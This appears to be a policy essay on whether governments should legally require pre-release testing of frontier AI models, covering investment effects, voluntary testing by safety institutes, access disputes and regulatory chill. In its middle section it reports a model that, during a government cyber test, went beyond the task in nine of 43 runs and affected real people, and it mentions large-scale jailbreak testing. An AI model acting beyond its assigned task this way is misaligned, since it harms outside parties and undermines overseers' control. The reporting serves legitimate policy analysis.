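Researchers have had little time to study an enforced frontier testing duty, so people who worry that one would deter investment usually cite the GDPR. Australia's Productivity Commission (2025) collected much of the research on the GDPR's effects in the final report of its inquiry into data and digital technology. One study, by Jian Jia and colleagues, found that venture investment in European technology firms fell by 24% relative to the United States after the regulation took effect. Another found that the number of new apps entering the market halved. Large firms surveyed in 2018 had spent an average of more than US$3 million preparing to comply, and the burden was proportionally heavier for smaller firms.

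The Productivity Commission acknowledged that most of this evidence covers only the short term, and that the effects may have faded as firms adapted. Some of the effects may also reflect changes in market concentration. A comparison with the United States could understate the damage, because the GDPR affected many American firms too. It could also overstate the damage, because any money that moved from Europe to America lowers the European total and raises the American one.

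These findings are a good reason to be cautious about broad rules. The GDPR applies to almost any business that handles personal data, including the start-ups that venture capitalists fund. Canada's AIDA amendments and Australia's 2024 guardrails were somewhat similar in scope, but a duty limited to frontier models would apply to a handful of very large developers. A start-up that builds a product on someone else's model would have no obligations under it, unless the law also covered businesses that modify models, as South Korea's draft notice does.

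South Korea is the obvious place to look for an effect of AI law itself. Companies knew its Act was coming when they announced several large plans there in autumn 2025, a few months before it took effect. OpenAI signed letters of intent with Samsung and SK on memory chips and data centres. Amazon's cloud business said it would invest at least US$5 billion more in the country by 2031, and Nvidia agreed to supply more than 260,000 AI chips to the government and Korean companies.

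These announcements show that an AI law does not always deter investors, but they show little more than that. Korea's safety duty applied to no known model when it took effect, and building a data centre does not bring a company under it. Korea also makes most of the advanced memory chips that AI systems need, which would attract OpenAI and Nvidia under almost any law. Nvidia announced a sale, and the other companies made promises that they may not keep in full. Nobody knows how much they would have promised without the Act.

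Announcements in other countries point the same way. President Macron announced €109 billion of private AI investment in France six months after the EU's AI Act became law. In June 2025, when the Australian government's declared policy was still to introduce mandatory guardrails, Amazon promised to spend A$20 billion on data centres there over five years. In February 2026, when Britain's testing bill was still officially postponed, not abandoned, OpenAI announced that London would have its largest research hub outside San Francisco (MLex's *OpenAI London research hub reaffirms UK as leader for safe AI* (2026)). OpenAI may have guessed that the bill would never appear, but the hub was the kind of investment that ministers most feared losing, because its researchers were to be responsible for key parts of frontier model development.

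Companies deciding where to build a data centre also weigh factors such as electricity, land, planning rules, skilled staff and nearby customers. These probably matter far more than a £1 million model test, which the company has to complete wherever it builds. A government that wanted more AI investment would do better to speed up grid connections than to drop a testing duty.

### The A$116 billion estimate

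In Australia, the Productivity Commission's interim report of August 2025, *Harnessing data and digital technology*, recommended pausing the mandatory guardrails and estimated that AI could add A$116 billion to the economy over the next decade. The commission's press release put the figure under the heading "Regulating AI for growth". InnovationAus went further with the headline "PC wants stay on AI rules to unlock $116bn". Readers could easily have concluded that the guardrails would cost Australia that amount.

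The calculation, which the final report sets out in an appendix, contains nothing about guardrails. It starts from work by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who multiplied the share of economic activity that AI will affect by the productivity gain in that share. The Productivity Commission replaced some of his assumptions with more optimistic ones:

- AI could help with 20% of tasks, as Acemoglu assumed, and firms would find it profitable to use in 70% of those instead of his 23%. This gives 14% of economic activity. The 70% is the midpoint between 50% for systems that firms build themselves and 90% for ready-made ones.
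- Productivity in the affected activity would rise by 16.4%. This assumes that AI saves 21.5% of the labour in a task, and that in half of cases it saves equipment and office space as well.
- Multiplying 14% by 16.4% gives a gain of 2.3% in multifactor productivity, which measures how much the economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital.
- Dividing 2.3% by labour's share of national income, 53%, converts it into a rise of about 4.3% in output per worker. Applied to an economy of A$2.67 trillion, that is roughly A$116 billion, or A$4,400 a person.

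None of these inputs depends on whether developers must test their models. The commission states in its appendix that it could not directly estimate the effects of AI reforms. The A$116 billion is therefore an estimate of what AI might be worth, with or without guardrails. It is also uncertain, as the commission got A$26 billion when it used the lowest of the forecasts it reviewed.

Regulation could still affect the result through the 70%, if it made firms slower to adopt AI. Each percentage point off that figure would reduce the total by about A$1.7 billion. An opponent of the guardrails would therefore have to show that testing would put off a certain share of users. The commission derived its 70% from computing costs and the price of ready-made systems, and did not ask how a testing duty would change it. It also said that consistent and reliable regulation can build trust and make businesses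 more willing to adopt AI, which would raise the figure.

The Productivity Commission had better arguments against the guardrails than this number. It thought they might duplicate existing law, for example on medical devices, and that they regulated companies' procedures without directly preventing harm. It also objected that they could cover common tools such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. That objection is reasonable against a rule for "high-risk" AI but weaker against a frontier testing duty, which is meant for the kind of model those tools run on.

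Its strongest point about investment was that the threat of regulation alone can make firms wait. The Australian Information Industry Association told the inquiry that unfinished legislation was having a "wait-and-see" effect. MYOB, a software company, asked what was happening to the guardrails and who in the supply chain would be responsible for what. Montu, a health company, worried about excessive rules but said that a lack of clear regulation also creates risks. *AI, Productivity, and Australia's Choice of Regulatory Framework* (2025), a paper responding to the interim report, also argued that ambiguous rules delay adoption and may distort investment.

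These complaints are about not knowing what the law will be, and a government can address them either by passing a clear law or by dropping its plans for one. The change might be small for the largest firms, since many of them told the government they already followed practices similar to the guardrails.

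## Can voluntary testing by safety institutes replace a legal duty?

A government without a testing duty can still say its experts test the models. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that Kanishka Narayan told MPs in July 2026 that legislation could eventually form part of Britain's approach, but that the UK institute already received recent frontier models before deployment. In a Lords exchange reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, another minister called the institute "one of the only labs in the world" to have engaged with every frontier company before deployment.

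The argument against a law is that developers hand over their models willingly because they get free expert testing. They are more open with an institute that cannot fine them than they would be with a regulator, and they fix the problems it finds. On this view, a law would add little except legal costs. This is a better argument than the fear of losing investment or models, because it addresses whether a law is needed and would hold even if no foreign government or company objected to one.

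### How a voluntary test works

The developer and the institute start with an agreement, whose detailed terms are mostly confidential.

The developer then decides what kind of access to give. Evaluators often want a model without the safeguards that customers get. The UK institute had such access in the summer of 2026, when it tested the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, which was its normal practice then but no longer is. Government testers can therefore cause harm too, and a law that gave them access to models should also require them to contain those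 models properly.

The time allowed for testing matters more than it might seem. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one run in a hundred. Each run takes 12 hours and the institute can do 24 at once, so it completes 48 a day. The chance of seeing the behaviour at least once in *n* runs is 1 - 0.99^*n*.

| Access before release | Runs | Chance of seeing the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 48 | 38% |
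| Three days | 144 | 76% |
| One week | 336 | 97% |

A developer that hands over its model the day before launch can truthfully say that the institute tested it before release, and the institute will probably have missed the problem. Under a voluntary arrangement the two sides negotiate the time, and the developer can always say no to more. (Behaviour as common as Mythos 5's, in about a fifth of runs, would show up quickly. Ten runs would reveal it nine times out of ten.)

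Developers usually learn the results of voluntary tests first, and the public learns much less. According to the UK Government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, the institute tests systems before and after deployment and works with companies to strengthen their safeguards. Raconteur's *Inside the UK’s AI Security Institute* counted only two detailed evaluations, alongside results for 22 models that the institute did not name. Testers made 1.8 million attempts to get past those models' safeguards and found more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, and every model was vulnerable. Withholding the names presumably makes companies more willing to take part, but a hospital choosing between two models can't tell which did worse.

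A dispute in December 2026 showed how much control a company keeps over an evaluation it volunteers for. Anthropic had given METR, a non-profit evaluator, internal data on how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and then redacted parts of METR's report. When Liam Byrne's committee asked for the full version, Anthropic refused in a letter of 4 December, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). The company called the missing material commercially sensitive and accepted that leaving it out "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". In a reply under the same title, Byrne (2026) asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Commercial secrecy is a fair reason not to publish the full report, but a weak reason not to show it to a committee in confidence.

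Because the developer makes the final decision on release, an institute that disagrees can only argue privately, publish its findings or warn ministers. These actions put real pressure on a company that cares about its reputation, but they all depend on the institute having had access to the model.

### Four institutes of very different sizes

Britain, Canada, Australia and Japan each rely on a safety institute instead of a law, and none of the four institutes can compel a developer to do anything.

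| Institute | Start | Funding | Main public work |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | November 2023 | About £66 million a year | Evaluations of frontier models, some of them named |
| Canadian | November 2024 | C$50 million over five years | Research funding and joint tests with other institutes |
| Australian | Early 2026 | A$29.9 million announced | Research and testing, partly with the UK institute |
| Japanese | February 2024 | Part of a government IT agency | Guides to evaluating and red-teaming AI systems |

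The UK institute had just over 30 technical researchers in May 2024, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*, and now has more than a hundred technical experts. Japan's institute had about 30 staff in total in 2025. Canada's funding is C$10 million a year, less than a tenth of Britain's.

An institute's size affects its access to models as well as the quality of its testing. A developer gains more from a hundred specialists, who may find a flaw its own staff missed, than from a small team that is still learning. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, the UK institute was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive it for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Canada, Australia and Japan did not receive this especially worrying model, even though they had institutes,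 agreements and goodwill.

Other governments could read what Britain published. According to the AI Security Institute, the British and Australian institutes also agreed in May 2026 to work together on evaluation methods and share research findings. But shared findings are a poor substitute for a country's own testing, because the British institute decides which questions to ask and the developer decides whether Britain gets the model. The argument that voluntary testing makes a law unnecessary therefore applies, at most, to Britain.

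### What Britain has got by asking

The UK institute's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, the first version of Mythos, is the best evidence for the voluntary approach. The institute tested the model on a simulated 32-step network attack. Mythos was the first model to complete the attack, and did so in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

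Ten attempts are too few to measure the success rate precisely, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. But an attacker only has to succeed once. At a rate of 30%, five attempts would give an 83% chance of at least one complete attack, so the result was alarming even with such a small sample.

The institute released its findings six days after Anthropic's announcement, and security experts cited them widely. On 15 April ministers referred to its testing in *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (Jarvis, 2026), which warned British companies that AI models were becoming able to find and exploit software weaknesses, work that had previously needed rare expertise. A regulator with statutory powers probably could not have moved much faster.

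The institute has had such access more than once. In June a minister told the Lords that it had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to both Mythos and Fable before release, and had used that access to identify risks in advance, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In early September it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. Access has clearly improved since the spring of 2024, when three of four developers had reportedly provided none.

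There is also some evidence that developers act on the institute's findings. After the institute published its report on Mythos 5's behaviour on 4 August, Anthropic investigated the nine runs itself and published the results in October. In the UK Government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, Narayan described the general approach as working with developers to find vulnerabilities and fix them before wide use.

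However, most of this evidence comes from the government and the companies, which both want the arrangement to look good. Outsiders cannot check how many weaknesses the institute reported, how many the developers fixed, or how many models they released with a known problem. A law could at least require those figures to be disclosed.

### Gemini 2.5 and the Seoul promises

The first serious dispute over whether a company had kept its commitments involved Google. On 25 March 2025 the company released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, labelled "experimental". It published a model card, a short document on a model's abilities and safety tests, about three weeks later.

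At Seoul, Google had promised to be open about how it assessed risk and to explain whether and how outsiders such as governments were involved. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google DeepMind of breaking the commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them and that its models went through rigorous checks, including by the UK institute and other outside testers.

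Both sides had reasonable arguments. The Seoul text set no deadline for publishing test results and allowed companies to withhold sensitive commercial information. Companies promised assessment before deployment, but the text did not specify whether an experimental public release counts as deployment. Google's description would also fit a test that the UK institute ran after 25 March.

Under a legal duty, a regulator or a court would decide what "deployment" meant, and the next company would know what the law required. Here, the parliamentarians could only write to Google, and Google could only reply. The voluntary commitment still had some value because it gave critics a promise to hold Google to, but no one had more authority to interpret that promise than the company accused of breaking it.

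### Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026. According to The Next Web, the Financial Times reported that the company had not let the UK institute test the model first, though comparable American organisations had access. It was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch. British officials feared a wider protectionist turn among American AI companies.

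Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) described the model as having the strongest overall cyber abilities of any the company had released. Anthropic also judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It had raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", partly because of recent incidents in cyber tests. METR also examined the model from outside the company, but it is not accountable to voters.

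Anthropic gave no public reason at first. The UK institute had published its critical report on Mythos 5 only four weeks earlier, but there is no evidence that Anthropic was retaliating, and a better explanation soon appeared. Voluntary testing still has a weakness, because an institute that depends on developers' goodwill has to wonder, each time it drafts a harsh report, whether it will see the next model, even if no developer ever retaliates.

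The British government avoided criticising Anthropic. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said the institute continued to work closely with the company and had tested GPT-6 Astra the week before, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026). Ministers had few other options, because Anthropic had broken no British law and so they had no penalty to threaten it with.

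The UK institute's position worsened with the next launches on 22 September, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had reportedly asked both companies not to share the new models with the institute until American authorities had tested them (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI*). A senior American official explained that they were "American companies" and that this had been the policy with every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the report (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*), and the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that it did not have access to Anthropic's model.

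MPs were meanwhile having trouble arranging a meeting with the institute. On 7 September Byrne complained to de Zoete that a meeting request made almost two months earlier had not been confirmed until that week, and that the institute had then offered a date when members were away (Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). The institute gave evidence on 13 October. A statute could easily fix this sort of problem by requiring the institute to report to Parliament.

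By then the US administration had withdrawn its request, according to a Telegraph report of 11 October carried in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). On 12 October the Cabinet Office announced that the institute was rigorously evaluating the latest generation of models, after work with developers and the US government, but did not name them. If it meant the models that went on sale on 22 September, the institute was testing them almost three weeks later.

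In a written answer on 3 December, a Foreign Office minister told Parliament that the institute "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment" (Reed and Elmore, 2026, in *USA*). That may well be true again, but three months earlier it would have been false for one of the world's most capable models, and British ministers could only negotiate.

The Next Web quoted three people who drew very different lessons. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, said an institute that relied on volunteered models "has no teeth" and wanted compulsory testing. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute expected more trouble, because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the decision a worrying precedent, noting that the UK institute has more overall capacity than its American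 counterpart. McBride's point is the hardest to answer. The developers had been willing to volunteer models for most of 2026 but stopped when their own government asked them to, so voluntary testing depended on that government as well as on the developers.

A legal duty would have changed that choice. In September a company had to weigh a request from the White House against a promise to London, and it faced no penalty for breaking the promise. With an access duty in force, it could have told the White House that it had to give the UK institute the model before selling it in Britain. The White House might not have accepted this, but a company can more easily refuse a request when complying would break the law.

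The EU's experience shows that having a law doesn't automatically give testers access to models. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 in September after months of talks, and still did not have Mythos 5.1. The EU already had its AI Act, and the European Commission had gained the power to demand models a month earlier. ENISA doesn't hold that power itself, so the episode doesn't prove that the power is useless.

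### Would compulsion end cooperation?

The best objection to an access duty is that it might make testing worse. A developer that cooperates voluntarily may lend its engineers, explain odd results and switch off safeguards on request. Under a statute, it could hand over only what the law required and have lawyers answer the questions. If any finding might lead to a fine, its staff would also have a reason to stop reporting problems they weren't asked about.

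Other inspectors face this problem too. British health and safety inspectors can enter a workplace at any reasonable time and stop dangerous work immediately, yet they spend much of their time giving advice. Bank supervisors can demand documents and commission outside reviews at the bank's expense. They still depend on banks to report problems, so the rules require a bank to be open with its regulator and to disclose anything the regulator would reasonably expect to know. Hiding a loss therefore gets a bank into more trouble than reporting it.

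Air accident investigation is probably the closest model for an AI institute. Britain's investigators have legal powers to examine wreckage, take evidence and question witnesses. They work to prevent future accidents and don't assign blame. A separate body, the Civil Aviation Authority, regulates the airlines. Because the investigators don't impose penalties, pilots can talk to them fairly freely.

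Britain could divide the work in the same way. The institute would remain a technical body with a right of access to the model, and would not need to fine anyone for a bad test result. A regulator, which Byrne's committee has in effect called for, would deal with companies that refused access. Developers would keep most of what they like about the present arrangement, except that they could no longer leave it.

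These comparisons are imperfect because banks and airlines need a licence to operate in Britain and have branches and aircraft there, so they can't easily avoid a difficult regulator. A developer in San Francisco has more choice. But developers have undermined the idea that a law would make them less cooperative. In its letter to Byrne, Anthropic mentioned that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just published five principles for AI safety legislation, including a speed limit on AI that improves itself. A company that asks for that is unlikely to stop cooperating with the UK institute because Parliament has given the institute a right to test.

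A statute could still be drafted too narrowly. If it gave the institute "access to the model", the institute might get only the version that any customer gets, which is less than Anthropic provided voluntarily for Mythos 5. The EU's rules address this by extending access to everything the provider's own employees can reach. A British law could set the same requirement as a minimum.

### What an access duty could not fix

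Mythos 5.1 complicates the case for a law. Anthropic's announcement described it as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations", so a British duty that applied when a company offered a model in Britain would not have covered it. But Mythos 5.1 has the same underlying model as Fable 5.1, which went on general sale the same day with different safeguards. A well-drafted duty would apply to the underlying model, so that selling Fable 5.1 in Britain would give the institute a right to test that model without the safeguards. Under a duty that applied only to the product on sale, the institute could have tested Fable 5.1 only with its safeguards in place.

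If a developer stayed out of the British market entirely, the institute would have no right to test its model, however the law was drafted, and people abroad could still use the model to attack British hospitals and banks. The same is true of a model that a company uses only internally.

Parliament also could not overrule the US government. An American company formally ordered not to share a model, as in the export control directive of June 2026, would obey and, if necessary, stop selling in Britain. In July researchers told MPs that the country could not rely on continued access to the most advanced systems, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026). When Byrne asked ministers about this dependence that week, Narayan answered with what he called a ladder of strategic leverage: secure enough chips, buy from several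 suppliers, and build some things at home (Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026)). These steps might eventually give Britain more bargaining power, but they would not give evaluators access to an unreleased model. A legal duty would not secure that access either if Washington was determined to block it.

A safety institute can test a model with open weights for as long as it likes without any right of access, but only after the weights are published, when it is too late to keep the model from anyone.

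Canada, Australia and Japan would face a more ordinary obstacle, because a right to test is useful only if a country has enough qualified people to do the testing. If Canada had passed an access duty in 2026, its institute, with about C$10 million a year, would have had to examine the same models as Britain's hundred specialists, perhaps in the same week. It would do better to send a few people to London and rely on joint results. The law would then have to let the institutes share confidential findings about an unreleased model. Under a voluntary agreement, they can do this only if the developer consents.

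## Principled choice or regulatory chill?

A minister might decide against a testing duty because developers already give the country's safety institute access to their models voluntarily, or because Washington might impose a tariff. The first would be a principled choice, which rests on the merits of the measure and which the government would have made without any outside threat. The second would be regulatory chill, in which a state drops, delays or weakens a measure it would otherwise have adopted because it expects an outside party to penalise it.

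A government's reason for not requiring testing affects what might change its mind. Better evidence about testing could persuade a government that made a principled choice, but one that fears retaliation may already accept the evidence and needs allies or some protection against its effects.

### Chill in investment law

The idea of regulatory chill comes mainly from research on investment treaties. Thousands of these treaties let a foreign company seek compensation from a government before three arbitrators instead of a national court. The arbitrators can't strike down a law, but they have ordered governments to pay hundreds of millions of dollars, and sometimes billions. Critics worry that fear of such claims keeps governments from passing good laws.

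Tienhaara (2017), in *Regulatory Chill in a Warming World*, distinguishes three kinds of chill:

- Chill in anticipation, which she calls internalization chill. Officials consider possible disputes before they start drafting, so some proposals never reach paper.
- Chill in response to a specific threat. Indonesia, for example, allowed open-pit mining in protected forests after a threat of arbitration.
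- Chill by precedent, or cross-border chill. The tobacco company Philip Morris brought a claim against Australia over plain cigarette packaging, and New Zealand delayed its own packaging law until that dispute was over.

In the New Zealand case the company did not need to win. It lost against Australia, but the delay was worth money to it.

AI testing laws have not led to investment claims of this kind. The nearest equivalents are American tariffs and export controls, which probably frighten governments more, because an arbitration claim must rest on a treaty's text and takes years, while a president can announce a tariff in an afternoon. Tienhaara notes that officials who know little about investment law are bad at telling when an investor is bluffing. Even well-informed officials may be unable to tell whether a tariff threat is a bluff.

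Washington has tried to deter other digital rules. The French think tank Ifri (2026) lists embassy investigations, bans on entering the United States, tariff threats and export controls among Washington's methods against European regulation. In *Allies’ reluctance to challenge US trade war spills over into regulatory world* (September 2025), Pandiello and Budryk reported that the EU had delayed a penalty against Google and softened some investigations of technology companies. These cases make it more plausible that US pressure could also chill a testing law, but they mostly concern platforms and competition.

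Some writers use the term more loosely. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* describes a "regulatory chill" spreading in the EU as politicians come to see rules as a burden on innovation. That may describe the mood fairly, but politicians who sincerely come to dislike regulation are not holding back out of fear. Counting every retreat from regulation as chill would make the term mean the same as "deregulation".

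Regulatory chill is also not always bad. The ALI Adviser's *Defrosting Regulatory Chill* compares investment treaties to the ropes that held Ulysses to the mast, because supporters want the treaties to deter states from passing laws that would harm investors. If Labour's testing bill was a bad idea, Britain may have benefited from its fear of Washington. Whether a government was chilled is therefore a separate question from whether its proposed law was good.

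### Why chill is hard to prove

The standing objection to the theory is that proving chill requires knowing what the government would have done without the threat, which nobody can observe. Governments have little reason to help, because few ministers want to admit that they gave up a useful law out of fear.

Tienhaara (2010), in *Regulatory Chill and the Threat of Arbitration*, argued that legal scholars had often dismissed regulatory chill too early, and that investigating it takes the methods of political science. Gus Van Harten and Dayna Scott used one such method, interviews, in IISD's *Investment Treaties and the Internal Vetting of Regulatory Proposals*. Their study drew on interviews with 51 policy insiders, mostly in the Canadian province of Ontario, and found that ministries had changed how they vetted proposals to account for possible claims. Christine Côté interviewed Canadian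 federal regulators and found that most knew little about such claims. The two findings are compatible, since a government lawyer may later check for a risk that the regulator has never heard of.

Berge and Berger (2019), in *Does investor-state dispute settlement lead to regulatory chill?*, wrote that most of the evidence consisted of anecdotes and case studies, and set out to test statistically the effect of investor claims on environmental regulation across many countries. Nobody could do the same for frontier testing duties, because there are too few laws and countries to compare.

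That leaves case studies, in which silence and leaks should carry different weight. Suppose an observer starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a government was chilled. If it was, there is a 30% chance that an insider tells a journalist so. If it wasn't, there is still a 5% chance that an insider wrongly says it was. These numbers are invented, but the pattern holds for any similar ones:

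| What the observer finds | Calculation | Chance that the government was chilled |
|---|---|---|
| A leak | 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.025) | 86% |
| No leak | 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.475) | 42% |

A leak is therefore much stronger evidence for regulatory chill than silence is against it, so the Labour sources who spoke to the Guardian in February 2025 are important evidence even though they were anonymous. The absence of similar reports from Canada, Australia and Japan makes chill there slightly less likely. It can't count as a sign that those governments hid their fear well, because then no evidence could count against the theory.

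### Other ways to lose a bill

Governments drop bills for many reasons, and several of them look like chill from outside.

Lobbying is the hardest to separate from regulatory chill. Tienhaara points out that companies use arguments, threats to leave and threats of arbitration together. In Australia, the tobacco industry told voters in advertisements that plain packaging would waste their taxes on lawsuits. It is useful to distinguish persuasion from threats. A minister whom a developer convinces that a test would be useless has changed their mind about the merits. It is regulatory chill if the minister drops the law because the developer threatens to withhold its models or an investor threatens to build elsewhere.

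A government might also learn that a proposed test doesn't work or that a cheaper rule would do the same job. If so, its officials can usually explain what they learned.

The trade publication PYMNTS groups the collapse of Canada's bill and Britain's choice not to pursue a comprehensive AI law with the EU's delays to parts of its AI Act. Shared fear of Washington, imitation or rivalry could each produce this pattern. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for states giving up or weakening rules because they want to lead in AI. Such a state fears falling behind, even if nobody is threatening it.

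Finally, parliaments run out of time. A bill can have a majority and no enemies abroad and still lapse because an election came first.

### Four tests

A charge of chill is convincing if the case passes four tests:

1. **Prior intention.** The government itself had committed to the measure. A proposal from a party working group or a think tank is not enough.
2. **Outside threat.** Somebody abroad threatened to impose a cost, or the government had a specific reason to expect it.
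3. **Sequence.** The government changed its plan after the threat, or after it had reason to expect one.
4. **No new reason.** Nothing new about the merits of the measure would explain the change.

The last test is whether the reason is new, because a reason the government already knew when it promised the law can't explain why it changed its mind.

New Zealand's packaging law meets all four tests for regulatory chill, as does the digital services tax that Trump pressed Canada to withdraw. The tests are less good at detecting anticipatory chill, because a government deterred early enough never forms an intention to legislate. They also can't show how much a threat mattered if a new reason for the decision arose at the same time.

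### The best case for not legislating

Applying the last test fairly requires knowing what the good reasons are. Four come up repeatedly, and none depends on fear of retaliation.

Australia's 2025 plan and Jonathan Reynolds, the British business secretary, both relied on the argument that existing law covers most harms. A bank that uses AI to refuse loans unfairly is already breaking the law, and the financial regulator understands banks better than a new AI regulator would. Leicht's *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* makes a related case for focusing on how people use AI. He thinks safety advocates in middle powers have damaged their credibility by pursuing leverage over American and Chinese developers, and could do more good by helping their countries deploy AI well.

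The best objection is that existing laws mostly act on the user, after the damage. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the rules of nineteen countries and the EU provision by provision. It found that prohibitions addressed how a system is used nearly four times as often as what it can do, and that about four in five of the responsible bodies had mandates older than general-purpose AI. The paper gives the example of sexual imagery of children. A developer's choices about training data and safety training determine whether a model can produce it, but the crime may happen wherever the model is available.

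So the argument is strong for lending or hiring and weak for dangerous capabilities, which no sector regulator has much reason to look for.

AI laws can go out of date quickly. Canada's original AI bill had no rules for general-purpose models, and ChatGPT came out five months later. Testing methods are changing quickly too. The UK institute told Prime Minister Andy Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). A law that prescribed today's tests might require companies to keep running them after they stopped being useful.

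But a law can create the testing duty and let a regulator set and update the tests. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee agreed that regulation must become more flexible to keep pace with the technology, and still wanted a statute. A duty to give the institute access to models before release would need particularly little updating, because it means much the same whatever a model can do. The institute's warning is also an argument against relying on voluntary tests, which use the same imperfect methods.

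**A small state cannot bind foreign developers.** Reynolds said it was "not as easy" as "pass a law and these risks will go away" (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). Narayan, the AI minister, said in his October speech that models anyone can download make it "impossible to be an isolated island". Krasodomski of Chatham House, a British foreign affairs think tank, similarly wants Britain to use its G20 presidency to lead on global guardrails but says it needs the United States and China on board (Krasodomski, 2026, *How the UK should push for safer AI*).

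The usual answer is that a country can set conditions for selling a model even if it has no power over the laboratory that made it. The EU and South Korea already do. This works for models that companies sell as a service, but not for downloadable ones. A British testing requirement would not stop anybody in Bristol from using a model that a Chinese company had published.

Leicht makes a stronger version of the argument. As Schwab and colleagues summarise it, countries could once regulate American technology firms from abroad because few people in Washington were paying attention, and now they can't. He also thinks enforcement of the EU Act against frontier developers is politically fragile. He may be right, but this version is partly about retaliation. Doubting that a law would work on models developed abroad is an objection on the merits, but a minister who rejects the law because Washington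 would force the country to drop it is giving in to regulatory chill, even if that prediction is sensible.

For a developer that must already assess its model under EU law and publish its safety framework under California law, a British or Australian law might only add paperwork.

Scholars disagree about how far such rules protect people in other countries, and Schwab and colleagues describe two views. One is that a company can sell the same model everywhere but give full documentation only to European customers, since documents are easier to change than models. The other is that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, so the code becomes a worldwide minimum for the companies that sign it.

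Both seem right about different things. If a European rule makes a company train its model to refuse requests for malware, Australians get that protection too. But Australian officials deciding whether to warn hospitals would need the assessment the company sent to Brussels, and they have no right to see it. The argument for relying on European rules also depends on a single regulator. Schwab and colleagues found no binding duty to evaluate a model in any jurisdiction they studied outside the EU. South Korea's law requires companies to assess risks but does not specify tests. If the European Commission enforces its rules weakly, the countries relying on it have no alternative.

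Together these reasons make a respectable case for enforcing existing law, funding a good institute, and leaving it to the EU to make testing compulsory. The case is strongest for countries like Australia and Canada, whose institutes are too small to test every frontier model anyway. It is weaker for Britain, which has the testers and lacks only a legal right of access to the models.

### Four hard cases

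Suppose a minister counts retaliation as one cost among others. A testing law would bring benefits worth £100 million and cost £60 million. The minister thinks there is a one-in-five chance that Washington will respond with a tariff costing £250 million, which adds an expected cost of £50 million. The law now looks £10 million worse than doing nothing, so the minister drops it.

This decision is reasonable, but it is also chill, because the law would have gone ahead without the threat. If the law had cost £120 million to begin with, the minister would have dropped it anyway. That would not be chill, even if the file showed that the minister had worried about tariffs, because the threat would not have changed the decision.

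The minister might also choose a weaker law. A disclosure duty with benefits of £50 million, costs of £20 million and only a one-in-twenty-five chance of the same tariff would still have an expected net benefit of £20 million. A threat can therefore weaken a law without stopping it, which is even harder to observe than an abandoned bill.

An American threat cannot have stopped a testing law that a government never planned to pass. The government may have had no such plans because it has spent decades avoiding quarrels with Washington, which would be regulatory chill in anticipation. But that explanation needs evidence, such as officials who remember removing a proposal because of how the Americans might react. Without such evidence, the same theory could explain the absence of any law in any country allied to the United States.

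Britain's AI bill would probably have had a better chance of passing if Kamala Harris had won the 2024 US election, but her victory would have changed more than the threats from Washington. President Biden's AI order would probably have survived, and British ministers who wanted to align with the United States would have been aligning with a government that favoured safety rules. A better way to isolate the effect of the threats is to consider what the same British cabinet would have done without them.

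A fairer comparison is with a Trump presidency that revoked Biden's order but made no threats against other countries. Some British ministers would still have wanted to wait and see what the Americans did, and delay for that reason alone would have been imitation or ordinary caution. The bill would probably have had a better chance than it did, but a smaller one than under Harris. People who attribute the whole difference between a Harris presidency and what happened to regulatory chill are therefore probably overstating it.

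If South Korea's National Assembly had voted in December 2025 instead of December 2024, its members would have known about the tariff threats and the trade text that Seoul agreed with Washington that November. The Act would still very likely have passed. The actual vote was almost unanimous, so the Act could have lost a hundred supporters and kept a comfortable majority.

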